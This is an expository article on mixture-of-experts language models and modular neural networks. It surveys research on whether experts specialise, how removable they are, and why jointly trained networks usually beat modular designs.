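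| Muse Spark Open | Meta | October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | September 2026 | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | June 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | February 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | August 2026 | 125 billion | 6 billion | 4.8% |

A few of these totals are incomplete. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash has another 196 billion parameters in a separate memory, and it activates only 8 billion parameters per token while reading a prompt. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has another 51 billion in a table for looking up short runs of tokens. Raschka also warns that the active share is only a rough guide to cost, because it doesn't reflect routing overhead or how well a design suits the hardware.

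Experts have become small and numerous. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 93 layers. One layer is dense, and the other 92 have 896 routed experts each, for a total of 82,432. A token uses 16 of the routed experts per layer, along with two shared experts. DeepSeek V4-Pro selects 6 of 384 experts, and Ergo selects 8 of 256.

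The share of parameters in use at a time has fallen sharply since December 2023, when Mixtral 8x7B activated about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters, or 28%. DeepSeek's share fell from 5.5% in V3 to 3.1% in V4-Pro. The decline may be levelling off, at least in Moonshot's Kimi models. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion, or 3.2%, and K3 activates slightly more.

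Developers still release dense models at smaller sizes, where saving memory can matter more than saving arithmetic. The dense models in Raschka's gallery released since late April 2026 all have 33 billion parameters or fewer. They include a Qwen model with 27 billion and a Meta model with 29.6 billion. Every larger model in the gallery from that period is a mixture of experts.

Developers of closed models disclose much less. Google has described Gemini 1.5, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as sparse mixtures of experts without giving their parameter counts. OpenAI withheld both the architecture and the size of GPT-4 in its 2023 report, and Anthropic's system cards for Claude through 2025 gave neither. Developers have disclosed more about models whose weights they released. GPT-OSS 120B, the larger of OpenAI's open models from August 2025, is a mixture of experts that activates 5.1 billion of its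 117 billion parameters. Grok-1, whose weights xAI released in 2024, has 314 billion parameters and uses two of its eight experts for each token.

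## Whether experts in a mixture are usable modules

Routing ensures only that each token uses a few experts. Despite their name, these need not be specialists that a developer could remove, reuse or even describe, and load balancing often spreads one subject over many of them. Researchers disagree about what experts specialise in, partly because they have measured different things in different models.

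### What the router responds to

The best-known negative result concerns Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them for each token. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, ran text from several sources through the model and counted how often its first, middle and last layers used each expert. The proportions were nearly identical for scientific preprints, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of machine-generated maths problems. The choice of expert depended more clearly on the form of the text than on its subject. For example, indentation in computer code always went to the same experts. Consecutive tokens also shared a first-choice expert more often than expected by chance, with rates of 24% to 28% in the middle layer compared with 12.5%.

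Tokens with similar vectors get similar scores from a router, so they tend to go to the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, proved a bound on how far the scores can differ and confirmed the pattern in five trained mixtures. They attribute specialisation to the way a model arranges its vectors, which the router merely follows. Texts on different subjects tend to have different vectors, so they use somewhat different experts. But the arrangement need not match categories that people would recognise.

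In one test, researchers ran 60 language models' solutions to 30 competition maths problems through three mixtures. For each solution, they listed the experts that handled 80% of the tokens. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of these experts, roughly the same as one model's solutions to two different problems.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that Mixtral shows so little variation because its developers made all its experts from copies of one trained dense model. Reports show that several later mixtures do use different experts for different subjects.

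### Narrow jobs and unrelated jobs

Experts may also specialize in something much narrower than a subject. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared single neurons in 12 models, using 58 concepts such as parts of speech and types of code. One neuron inside an expert was often enough to detect a concept, whereas dense models tended to spread a concept over several neurons. The difference was larger in mixtures that use a smaller share of their experts for each token.

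They then labelled hundreds of experts in three models. For each expert, a language model read the 20 passages where the expert had its largest effect on the residual stream and wrote a one-sentence label. To test the label, a second language model used it to pick out the expert's passages from a mixed set of 20. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect result. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another completes abbreviations from role-playing games, and a third responds to the names of Iranian provinces and districts.

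To check the labels of 30 experts, Herbst and colleagues used sentences in which the label implied that the expert would promote a particular word, such as "room" after "the elephant in the". The expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the word in its layer, and the router didn't select it for 80% of the control sentences. This is good evidence about what an expert adds, but nobody removed the expert to see whether the model could finish the phrase without it.

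Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that a typical expert has many unrelated jobs. They studied two mixtures, OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b, with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many thousands, each ideally with a single meaning. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. A true subject specialist's features would all fall into one group. The average expert's features fell into about 11, and random features would have fallen into 16.6. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

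Pairing unrelated subjects in one expert may help the model. Text about herbs rarely contains C++, so the two jobs seldom interfere with each other, while two closely related jobs might. Balancing the load over small batches scatters each subject across experts, which could also contribute to these pairings.

Lasy and colleagues also retested the labelling method from *The Expert Strikes Back*, this time on passages that included each expert's ordinary work as well as its strongest effects. The labels scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues' own descriptions, which list an expert's separate jobs, scored 0.49 and 0.60 respectively.

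These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.8. A scorer that always answered "yes" would have got 0.67 in the earlier test, where half the passages belonged to the expert, but only 0.26 in the newer one, where 15% did. The newer test also used a stricter standard for a match. Even so, a label such as "closes LaTeX brackets" can be right about an expert's strongest contributions and leave out most of what it does.

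The better descriptions still fall well short of the reading test. On gpt-oss-20b, they matched 64% of the passages that used an expert, but more than half of the passages they matched did not use it.

### Specialisation across expert boundaries

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialisation among neurons instead. They ran six mixtures on nine kinds of text, covering chat, maths, medicine, Chinese and code, some of it in multiple-choice form. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the weight the router gave its expert, and selected the top 6.25% for each kind of text.

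Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples of different kinds and about 6% expected by chance. The models therefore divide their work by subject and format, but the divisions fall inside individual experts.

They also explain why some researchers see some experts as subject specialists. For each kind of text, 13% to 23% of experts held unusually many of the neurons specific to that kind. Together these experts held 66% to 83% of such neurons. The router sent them a larger share of that text than of other text, but they also processed the other kinds.

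Most of these findings are compatible. Jiang and colleagues averaged over whole subjects, which would hide an expert that closes brackets in every subject, or one that handles both herbs and C++. The strongest passages for an expert may all come from one of its jobs, so a label based on them can look precise. Experts can also specialize partly by subject without dividing the subjects cleanly. The models differ too. Mixtral uses a quarter of its experts for each token, and Herbst and colleagues found its neurons harder to interpret than those of sparser mixtures. The remaining disagreement is over how much of an expert's work a short label can cover, and the retest suggests it is often a small part.

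### Removing experts from an ordinary mixture

A specialised part may not be separable, so removal needs its own test. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) ran one on a very small model, with about 80 million parameters and 8,192 experts of one neuron each. Judging by the words each expert promoted, about 15% had one clear meaning, such as European capitals, and 65% had mixed meanings. Most of the others dealt with very common tokens or turned one kind of word into another.

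When Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked one geographical expert, the probability of geographical words fell by 23% on relevant prompts. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but neither did blocking an expert in number words, because the router seldom chose it for the test prompts. So blocking an expert with a clear label didn't always have an effect.

In larger mixtures, the result of removing experts can depend on the test text. In each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the 12 of 32 experts that the model used most on a single paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics, but it rose substantially on text that included answers. The model had used nearly the same experts to process unrelated prompts, and began to use different ones when it answered them.

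If experts were the natural units of a mixture, removing whole experts should do less harm than removing the same share of neurons from many experts. Zhou and colleagues tested this and got mixed results. When they kept three-quarters of GLM-4.7-Flash, the better of their neuron methods averaged 71.9 on 11 tasks and a method that removes whole experts averaged 69.0, compared with 74.7 for the full model. When they kept half of a Qwen3 model, both methods did serious damage, but removing whole experts was better, with 60.8 against 52.7, compared with 78.5 for the full model.

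Researchers have also removed half of a mixture's experts and kept most of its ability to write code. Lasy and colleagues point out that such results show which experts take part in a task, but not what else those experts do. The uneven spread of safety behaviour among experts is also a known weakness of mixtures.

### Experts for labelled domains

A developer can instead decide in advance what each expert will learn. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained models on eight sources of text, including court opinions, medical papers and product reviews, and gave each source its own expert in every layer. During training, a document's source label determined which expert processed its tokens, so the model needed no learned router. A developer could later add an expert for a new source, or remove one to restrict access to unwanted material.

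DEMix's gain in accuracy over dense models shrank as the models grew. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better, for models that took the same time to train. The sizes listed are for the dense models, and the DEMix models have more parameters, up to 7 billion for the largest.

| Model | 125 million | 350 million | 760 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 20.6 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 13.8 |
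| Dense model with equal data from each source and a token naming the source | 19.2 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 13.4 |
| DEMix, one expert for each document | 18.4 | 15.5 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| DEMix, blending several experts | 17.8 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 13.4 |

At the largest size, a label at the start of the text helped a dense model as much as separate experts did. The separate experts still had the advantage of being removable, but they required storing over five times as many parameters.

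In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) took separately trained models for maths, code and Wikipedia, along with the general model Llama 2, and turned their MLPs into the experts of one mixture. They averaged the remaining layers and then trained the whole mixture on all the data together. After joint training, the experts only partly kept to their subjects. The router sent one set of maths problems mainly to the maths expert, but it preferred the code and general experts for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Load balancing usually works against subject specialists, but in this mixture the router stopped using the code expert altogether without it.

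Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, avoided the joint stage so that organisations could contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each data owner copies the MLPs of the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters. The owner then trains the copy in a small mixture with the original, keeping the original MLPs and all the attention layers frozen. Every new expert therefore learns to work with the same public expert, although it is never trained with the other new ones. The owner also trains one row of router weights, which starts as the average of vectors representing the owner's documents.

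To assemble the full model, the developer puts the experts side by side and stacks their router rows. Removing an expert and its row removes everything the model learned from that owner's data, because no other parameter was trained on that data. In a version with four experts, training each new expert alongside the frozen public one raised the average score from 38.8 to 46.7.

After the router was trained a little further on public data, that version scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture with unrestricted access to the data scored 46.3 with the same training compute, which was enough for only half the data, and 51.5 with twice the compute and all the data. Separate training therefore did better than the ordinary design with equal compute, but nearly four points worse with equal data. The full FlexOlmo model also takes a lot of compute to run, because 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters are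 active for each token.

Removing an expert can take away only what the rest of the model hasn't learned from other text. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, performance fell on writing news articles and hardly changed on unrelated tasks, so the expert passed the removal test for a good module. But the public model had already scored 76.0 at writing news without any news expert, compared with 80.7 for the full model. Removing the expert therefore removes the influence of the news data but leaves most of the ability to write news. More could be lost in maths, where the public model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5.

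DEMix and FlexOlmo need someone to divide the training data into domains. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) also relies on labels, but keeps the router and adds a loss term that encourages it to send each task to its own expert. In the experiments, tasks and experts matched up much more clearly than with ordinary training, and accuracy was about the same.

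### EMO: one pool of experts for each document

EMO uses document boundaries instead of labels. Wang, Bhagia and Min reasoned that tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, so they should share a limited set of experts. An earlier comparison, *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024), gave this idea some support. Routers that chose experts for a whole sequence produced weak specialisation by topic, while routers that chose for each token produced none.

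During training, EMO's router first calculates a probability pₜ(i) for every token t and expert i, as in a standard mixture. It then averages these over the document's T tokens and puts the d experts with the highest averages into a pool:

D = the d experts with the largest values of (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(i)

Each token may use only experts in D. The router rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one,

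p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σⱼ pₜ(j), with the sum over the experts j in D

and chooses the token's experts from these.

Suppose a document has two tokens, there are four experts, and the pool holds two. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Second token | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0.150 | 0.225 |

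If each token uses one expert, the second token would normally go to expert 4. But the pool contains only experts 1 and 2, so the token goes to expert 2, whose rescaled probability is 0.35 / 0.45, or 0.78. Expert 2 is therefore trained on a token it would otherwise have missed, and over many documents the experts that share a pool learn to cover a subject together.

The size of the pool varies at random from document to document. In a shorter training run, a model that always used pools of 32 experts scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts and 33.6% with all 128. A model trained with random pool sizes scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128.

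The main EMO model has 1 billion active and 14 billion total parameters, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Wang, Bhagia and Min removed all but the experts that its router favoured on a few examples from a subject, then tested the remaining model on that subject. With 25% of the experts kept, EMO's score fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for a standard mixture with the same design and data. With 12.5% kept, EMO's score fell by about 3 points and the standard mixture's by about 15. On MMLU, a fall of 15 points would leave the standard mixture close to the 25% expected from guessing.

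| Experts kept in each layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 17.6% | 11.7% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 14.7% | 6.9% |

These averages leave out the miscellaneous category of MMLU and MMLU-Pro. On such general questions, small subsets of EMO did worse than small models trained from scratch, as one would expect if the knowledge is stored in separate groups of experts.

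EMO's groups also make more sense to people. When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, EMO's groups included health, film and music reviews, and US politics, while the standard mixture's included prepositions and definite articles.

The full EMO model is behind the standard mixture on four of the five measures Wang, Bhagia and Min report, so their description of it as matching the mixture is slightly too favourable.

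| Test | Standard mixture | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The average difference is about one point. It could be partly chance, but EMO also did worse on the same four measures when both models trained on 130 billion tokens, so a small disadvantage seems more likely than none.

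Developers can add some of this structure late in training. When the researchers applied the pool rule to a standard mixture only during the last 50 billion tokens of training, its MMLU score was 42.3% with all the experts and 38.8% with 32. The drop is larger than EMO's but much smaller than an unmodified mixture's.

Researchers also took 32 experts out of EMO, trained them further as a separate model, and returned them to the full one. The full model improved, but not to the level of the separate model. This is some evidence that experts can be reused, though only within the network they came from.

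EMO's experiments show that a small group of experts is enough for a subject, but not that the model needs that group. If a developer deleted the 32 experts that EMO uses most for biology, the model might still answer many biology questions using the other 96, the attention layers and the shared expert that every token uses. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off groups of experts to block gambling or adult content for children, or to restrict risky biomedical knowledge. To test whether this works, a developer would need to delete the relevant group and measure how well the model still performs on the subject, including after someone tries to retrain it on that subject.

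## Why jointly trained single networks usually won

Most modular networks were designed so that people could reuse or remove their parts, but most of them lost to networks trained as a whole. Mixtures of experts survived, but developers train the experts jointly and value the approach mainly because it saves compute. This pattern has five plausible explanations, which are compatible with one another, though none fits every design.

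### The router and the modules need each other

A router can't learn which module suits an input until the modules differ, and they come to differ only if it sends them different inputs. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The router and the modules both start out random, so the router at first learns from scores that mean little, and every change in its choices changes what the modules learn.

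They illustrate routing collapse with data that follow two lines. In a version with invented numbers, half the points lie on y = x and half on y = 3x. Each of two modules multiplies its input by one learned number, which starts at 2 in the first module and −4 in the second. The first module's predictions are closer on every point, so the router sends it all the data. Since 2 is also the best compromise between the two lines, the first module stays there, with an error of |x| on every point. The second module could have learned y = 3x exactly, but it receives no points to learn from.

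A router with too much freedom has the opposite problem. Suppose three modules multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8, and the router may apply one, two or three in a row, which gives 19 different slopes. If the router picks a separate path for each point, it can use these slopes to fit random noise in data whose underlying relationship is a single line.

Rosenbaum and colleagues tested routing on small photographs and on a language task with three possible answers. When a single router had to choose modules from the input alone, it did no better than guessing on the photographs. On the language task it scored 0%, because it always picked a fourth answer that existed only in the software. Using a separate router for each layer helped, but accuracy on the photographs was still about 30% below that of systems whose routers received the name of the task, and lower than that of systems without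 any routing.

Real tasks don't come with a known division of labour, so when a modular network does badly, it is hard to tell whether it missed the right division or found it and gained nothing. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore built tasks with known rules. In the simplest, each example has two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that names one of several rules. The answer is

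y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

where each rule has its own constants α and β. They built similar tasks for attention and recurrent networks, and compared four kinds of model:

- The monolithic network receives the numbers and the name of the rule.
- The modular network has as many modules as there are rules. Each module produces an answer and a confidence score, which sets its weight in the total.
- The rule-weighted network is the same, except that the weights depend only on the name of the rule, so the numbers can't mislead it.
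- The perfectly routed network always uses one particular module for each rule.

A large enough monolithic network can compute anything the three modular models can, so modules can only help by making learning easier. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. They gave competing models roughly the same number of parameters and generated new data at every training step so that no model ran short of examples.

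The perfectly routed network performed best most often, and its advantage was largest with many rules. With only a few rules, the monolithic network did about as well and sometimes better. The ordinary modular network beat the monolithic one overall, but usually by a small margin, because end-to-end training did not find the right division. Some modules handled several rules and others handled none. This collapse got worse as the number of rules grew, which is when a good division would have helped most. The rule-weighted network collapsed somewhat less but fell well short of perfect routing, even though it could have chosen the right module from the rule's name alone.

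Poor routing therefore explains why modules gained so little in these experiments, but not why they would lose, since the imperfect modular network still did slightly better. Routing can also be learned. Load balancing prevents collapse in mixtures with hundreds of experts per layer. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes another remedy, which uses loss terms to make modules compete for inputs. The modules specialised without lowering accuracy, though the method divided only a few layers of each network.

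### What tasks gain by sharing weights

If ten tasks have 1,000 examples each, a shared layer learns from all 10,000, while ten separate layers learn from 1,000 each. Sharing helps when the tasks' updates to a weight go in the same direction, and hurts when they go in opposite directions and cancel out. Rosenbaum and colleagues call this the trade-off between transfer and interference. They add that some interference is useful, because it can keep a network from fitting the noise in a small group of examples.

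The evidence that sharing favours single networks is modest. Joint training beat separate networks by only two points in van de Ven and colleagues' comparison, and PackNet did better than a jointly trained network on one dataset and worse on another. FlexOlmo's separately trained experts did worse than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the same data, but that model used twice the compute.

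Joint training also doesn't guarantee that a network will reuse the same weights for what its tasks have in common. Csordás and colleagues looked for shared weights by freezing a trained network and learning a mask for each sub-task that removes every weight the sub-task doesn't need. When a network had to add or multiply two numbers through the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between. When a network learned the same addition twice, with separate inputs and outputs, the two copies shared very few weights. Sharing therefore depended more on where the data entered and left the network than on how similar the tasks were.

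A second experiment used handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on the tasks one after another, freezing the weights each task used. Every task got a new first layer, which could learn to undo the shuffling, so the later layers could have served all the tasks. But the tasks shared few of the weights in those later layers until the network ran out of free ones.

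The masks did reveal some parts that were close to removable. In image networks trained on ten classes, Csordás and colleagues removed the weights needed for only one class. Accuracy fell sharply on that class but hardly changed on the others. Without its airplane weights, a network tended to label planes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

Reuse was much rarer. In a language task called SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into a series of actions. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on all the commands, then trained masks on a subset in which "jump" never appears with other words. That subset is enough to work out every rule. But in one network the mask removed almost half of the last layer's weights for the jump action, and accuracy on the missing combinations dropped. The network had learned some combinations with separate weights,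 although one rule for "twice" would have covered them all.

This method found no evidence that ordinary networks won by forming reusable modules of their own. Lasy and colleagues suggest that dense networks may contain hidden modules, and hope that studying mixtures of experts will lead to better tools for finding them. Whether modules form may also depend on the training method. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a penalty, based on noise that grows with signal strength, that leads networks to develop modular wiring and handle new combinations better.

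### Hand-designed structure and scale

Hand-designed structure is most useful when a network has too little data or compute to learn it. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that the history of AI shows this advantage to be temporary. Researchers tend to work as if their compute were fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of a problem, which improves results at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and general methods that can use far more of it, chiefly search and learning, later overtake the hand-designed ones.

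Sutton's examples include the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 through deep search, when most computer-chess researchers were trying to encode human understanding of the game. Something similar happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Parts of the history of modular networks fit this pattern. FiLM beat module networks that had been given the correct layouts. DEMix lost its advantage over a dense model with source labels as the models grew. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) offers weaker support, because it measured how closely image networks resemble activity in the primate brain, which is not the same as accuracy. Networks with less built-in structure needed more data to match convolutional ones, but the differences shrank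 as the datasets grew.

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of scale by training about 100 language models with ten architectures, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The plain transformer improved fastest as compute increased, although other designs beat it at some sizes. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the plain transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) and a higher one at the largest (1.55 against 1.49).

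Only one of the ten designs, the Switch Transformer, was modular in the sense of having separate experts. It is a mixture that uses one expert per token. Tay and colleagues fitted a line to each design's results to measure how quickly it improved with compute. The slope was 0.54 for the plain transformer and 0.23 for Switch. The individual results are weaker evidence against mixtures than this difference in slopes appears to be. The table gives compute in Tay and colleagues' units, and a lower loss is better.

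| Size | Plain transformer: compute | Plain transformer: loss | Switch: compute | Switch: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1.21 | 2.47 | 3.25 | 2.01 |
| Small | 3.70 | 2.02 | 4.63 | 1.85 |
| Base | 11.4 | 1.75 | 12.7 | 1.66 |
| Large | 34.3 | 1.61 | 23.0 | 1.56 |
| XL | 63.8 | 1.49 | 43.3 | 1.62 |

The large Switch model had a lower loss than the large plain transformer and used a third less compute. Only the XL model did badly, and Tay and colleagues say in a footnote that they scaled it poorly and that it isn't representative. From the tiny to the large size, a tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 0.59 for the plain transformer and 0.53 for Switch, a much smaller difference than the slopes suggest. Most large open models are now mixtures of experts.

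That outcome is consistent with Sutton's argument, because a mixture learns its own division of labour. But the argument doesn't explain why capsule networks lost on handwritten digits, a task that needs little data or compute. More data also can't replace built-in structure if the data lack the necessary information. FiLM, for example, did poorly on unseen pairs of characters in SQOOP despite a million training examples. And Sutton himself writes that modern computer vision networks still use convolution, a structure that people designed.

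### Hardware built for large matrices

Graphics processors work best when they apply one large matrix of weights to many inputs at once, because fetching a weight from memory takes much longer than multiplying by it. If 1,000 tokens pass through one matrix, the chip can use each weight 1,000 times after fetching it. If those tokens are divided evenly among 100 modules, each with a matrix that size, the chip must fetch 100 times as many weights and can use each one only 10 times.

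*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named after cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying matrices, and deep networks took off only after researchers began training them on graphics chips, which were made for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

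This advantage tends to reinforce itself. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million, so manufacturers design for calculations that paying customers already use. Faster chips for those calculations make the established networks more attractive. Among the modular designs, module networks had to process questions one at a time, and capsule operations ran poorly on accelerators.

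Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. For capsules there is other evidence, because they lost even in small experiments where speed made no difference. Mixtures of experts also needed new software and a lot of communication between chips, and engineers did that work once the savings were large enough. Unsuitable hardware may therefore delay a good design more often than it stops it. But each expert is an ordinary MLP that multiplies large matrices, so mixtures suited existing hardware better than capsules did.

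### One model for many uses

A general model is expensive to train, but its developer pays for the training only once. If training costs $100 million and the model serves 10,000 different uses, each use has to cover only $10,000. A module network for questions about pictures needed its own set of functions, and often a supply of correct layouts. Moving to questions about text meant designing much of this again, for fewer users than a general model has.

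The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Hooker describes a similar pattern in chips, where for decades specialised designs were rarely worth building because the next generation of general-purpose processors soon caught up with them. Cost also makes developers cautious about architecture, since a developer who can afford only one large training run has good reason to choose a design whose behaviour is known, even if another might turn out better. Tay and colleagues advise against risking an expensive run on a design that drastically changes the transformer's attention, and suggest that this risk may explain why most leading language models of the time were fairly conventional.

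But a model can serve many uses and still be modular inside. Thousands of LoRA adapters can share one base model, and a mixture of experts is as general as a dense model. A library of reusable modules would also spread its costs across many uses, which was one of the original hopes for modularity. Economics therefore helps explain why general systems replaced specialised ones, but it is little help in deciding how to build a general system.

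### Why modular networks should need fewer examples

There is also a theoretical argument that modular networks should have won on some tasks. The number of examples needed to learn a task can grow exponentially with its dimension, the number of independent ways its input can vary. Suppose a network must be trained on every combination of ten values of each variable. It needs 10 examples for one variable and a million for six. But if the answer is a sum of six functions, each depending on one variable, a network with a module for each variable has only 6 × 10 = 60 values to learn.

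Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, proved a more general version of this. Their modular network computes

ŷ(x) = (1/√K) Σⱼ ŷⱼ(Ûⱼᵀx)

Here K is the number of modules, and module j receives only Ûⱼᵀx, a short summary of the input x. If the task has the same form, the number of examples needed depends on the size of the summaries and the number of parameters, not on the dimension of the whole input.

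The proof relies on strong assumptions. It treats a network as a linear function of its parameters, so training always reaches the best fit and the difficulty that Mittal and colleagues observed cannot arise. The exponential growth for monolithic networks is also partly an assumption, chosen to agree with earlier theory. Many real tasks may not be sums of simpler ones.

The training problem reappeared in experiments on a task made of sine waves, where a modular network trained in the ordinary way needed more examples than a monolithic one. On a nonlinear version of the task, a modular network trained the same way had a lower test loss than the monolithic one (0.56 against 1.30).

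Boopathy and colleagues then added a step before training that searches for the summaries that let the modules fit the data with the smallest weights. This step lowered the loss on the nonlinear task to 0.39. It also beat both ordinary networks on the original sine-wave task and on a task of classifying several photographs at once. The number of examples needed still grew with the dimension, which they attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks. These results, like those from Mittal and colleagues' perfectly routed networks, suggest that a good division can be very valuable but that ordinary training often fails to find it.

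### How well each explanation fits each design

In the table, "strong" means experiments point directly to the cause, and "some" means the evidence fits the cause but has other possible explanations.

| Explanation | Neural module networks | Capsule networks | Separate parameters for each task | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The division is hard to learn | Strong: supplying layouts raised accuracy | Strong: many capsules died and routing hardly varied | Some: a problem only when nobody names the task | Strong, but load balancing largely prevents collapse |
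| Shared weights let tasks learn from one another | Mixed: separate image encoders helped on new combinations and hurt on familiar ones | None | Mixed: joint training won some comparisons and lost others | Some: separately trained experts did worse with equal data |
| Hand-designed structure loses value with scale | Some: FiLM won without layouts | Weak: capsules also lost on small tasks | None | Some for experts with labelled domains, none for learned routing |
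| Hardware favours large uniform operations | Some: each question needed its own network | Some: operations were slow, but speed doesn't explain the small experiments | Weak: adapters run efficiently | Evidence against: engineers adapted the systems |
| One general model spreads its cost | Indirect | None | Weak: adapters share a base model | None: a mixture is itself a general model |

The difficulty of learning how to divide a task among modules is the best-supported explanation, partly because researchers can test it in small experiments. They can't rerun the history of chips or of the language model market to test explanations based on those.

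Unequal tuning makes the comparison uncertain. Engineers have spent years finding good settings for ordinary networks, while a new modular design often gets little more than the settings in its first paper. Tay and colleagues trained all ten architectures with a setup close to that of T5, a plain transformer, which may have favoured the transformer. Mittal and colleagues used generic settings for every model. Rosenbaum and colleagues did not search extensively for good settings either, and expected that better results were possible. Unequal tuning can also favour the modular design. Capsule networks first looked good on distorted digits partly because the convolutional network in that comparison was weak.

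Scale is another difficulty. Nobody has trained a neural module network or a capsule network with close to the data and compute of a current language model, and Tay and colleagues found that the best architecture can change with model size. A fair test would give each design the same tuning effort at several sizes. Few groups could afford that, and even Tay and colleagues, who trained about 100 models, got the largest Switch model wrong.

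## Systems built from separately trained models

Many of these difficulties come from training a router and its modules at the same time. Developers can avoid them by training each model on its own task, with its own labels, and then connecting the finished models. The output that one model passes to another is usually something a person can read, such as a sentence or a list of objects. Self-driving cars worked this way for most of their history, partly because engineers expected separate parts to be easier to check for safety.

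### What an interface gives and takes away

A traditional self-driving system processes sensor data in three main stages. Perception finds lanes, cars and people, prediction estimates where the cars and people will go, and planning chooses a path. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) explains that this design is appealing because engineers can trace a fault to one stage and replace an algorithm there without rebuilding the rest. But perception typically passes on only a box and a label for each object, which leaves out context that the planner could use. And if perception misreads a traffic light, the car may crash even if the planner works correctly.

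Suppose, with invented numbers, that perception is right at 98% of difficult junctions. Prediction is right 97% of the time when perception is, and planning is right 99% of the time when both earlier stages are. If any mistake ruins the result, the share of junctions the car handles correctly is

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.941

The car fails at 59 junctions in every 1,000, although no single stage fails at more than 30. Engineers can see that prediction is the weakest stage, and halving its error would reduce the failures to 44. A single network with the same failure rate would not show them which part to improve.

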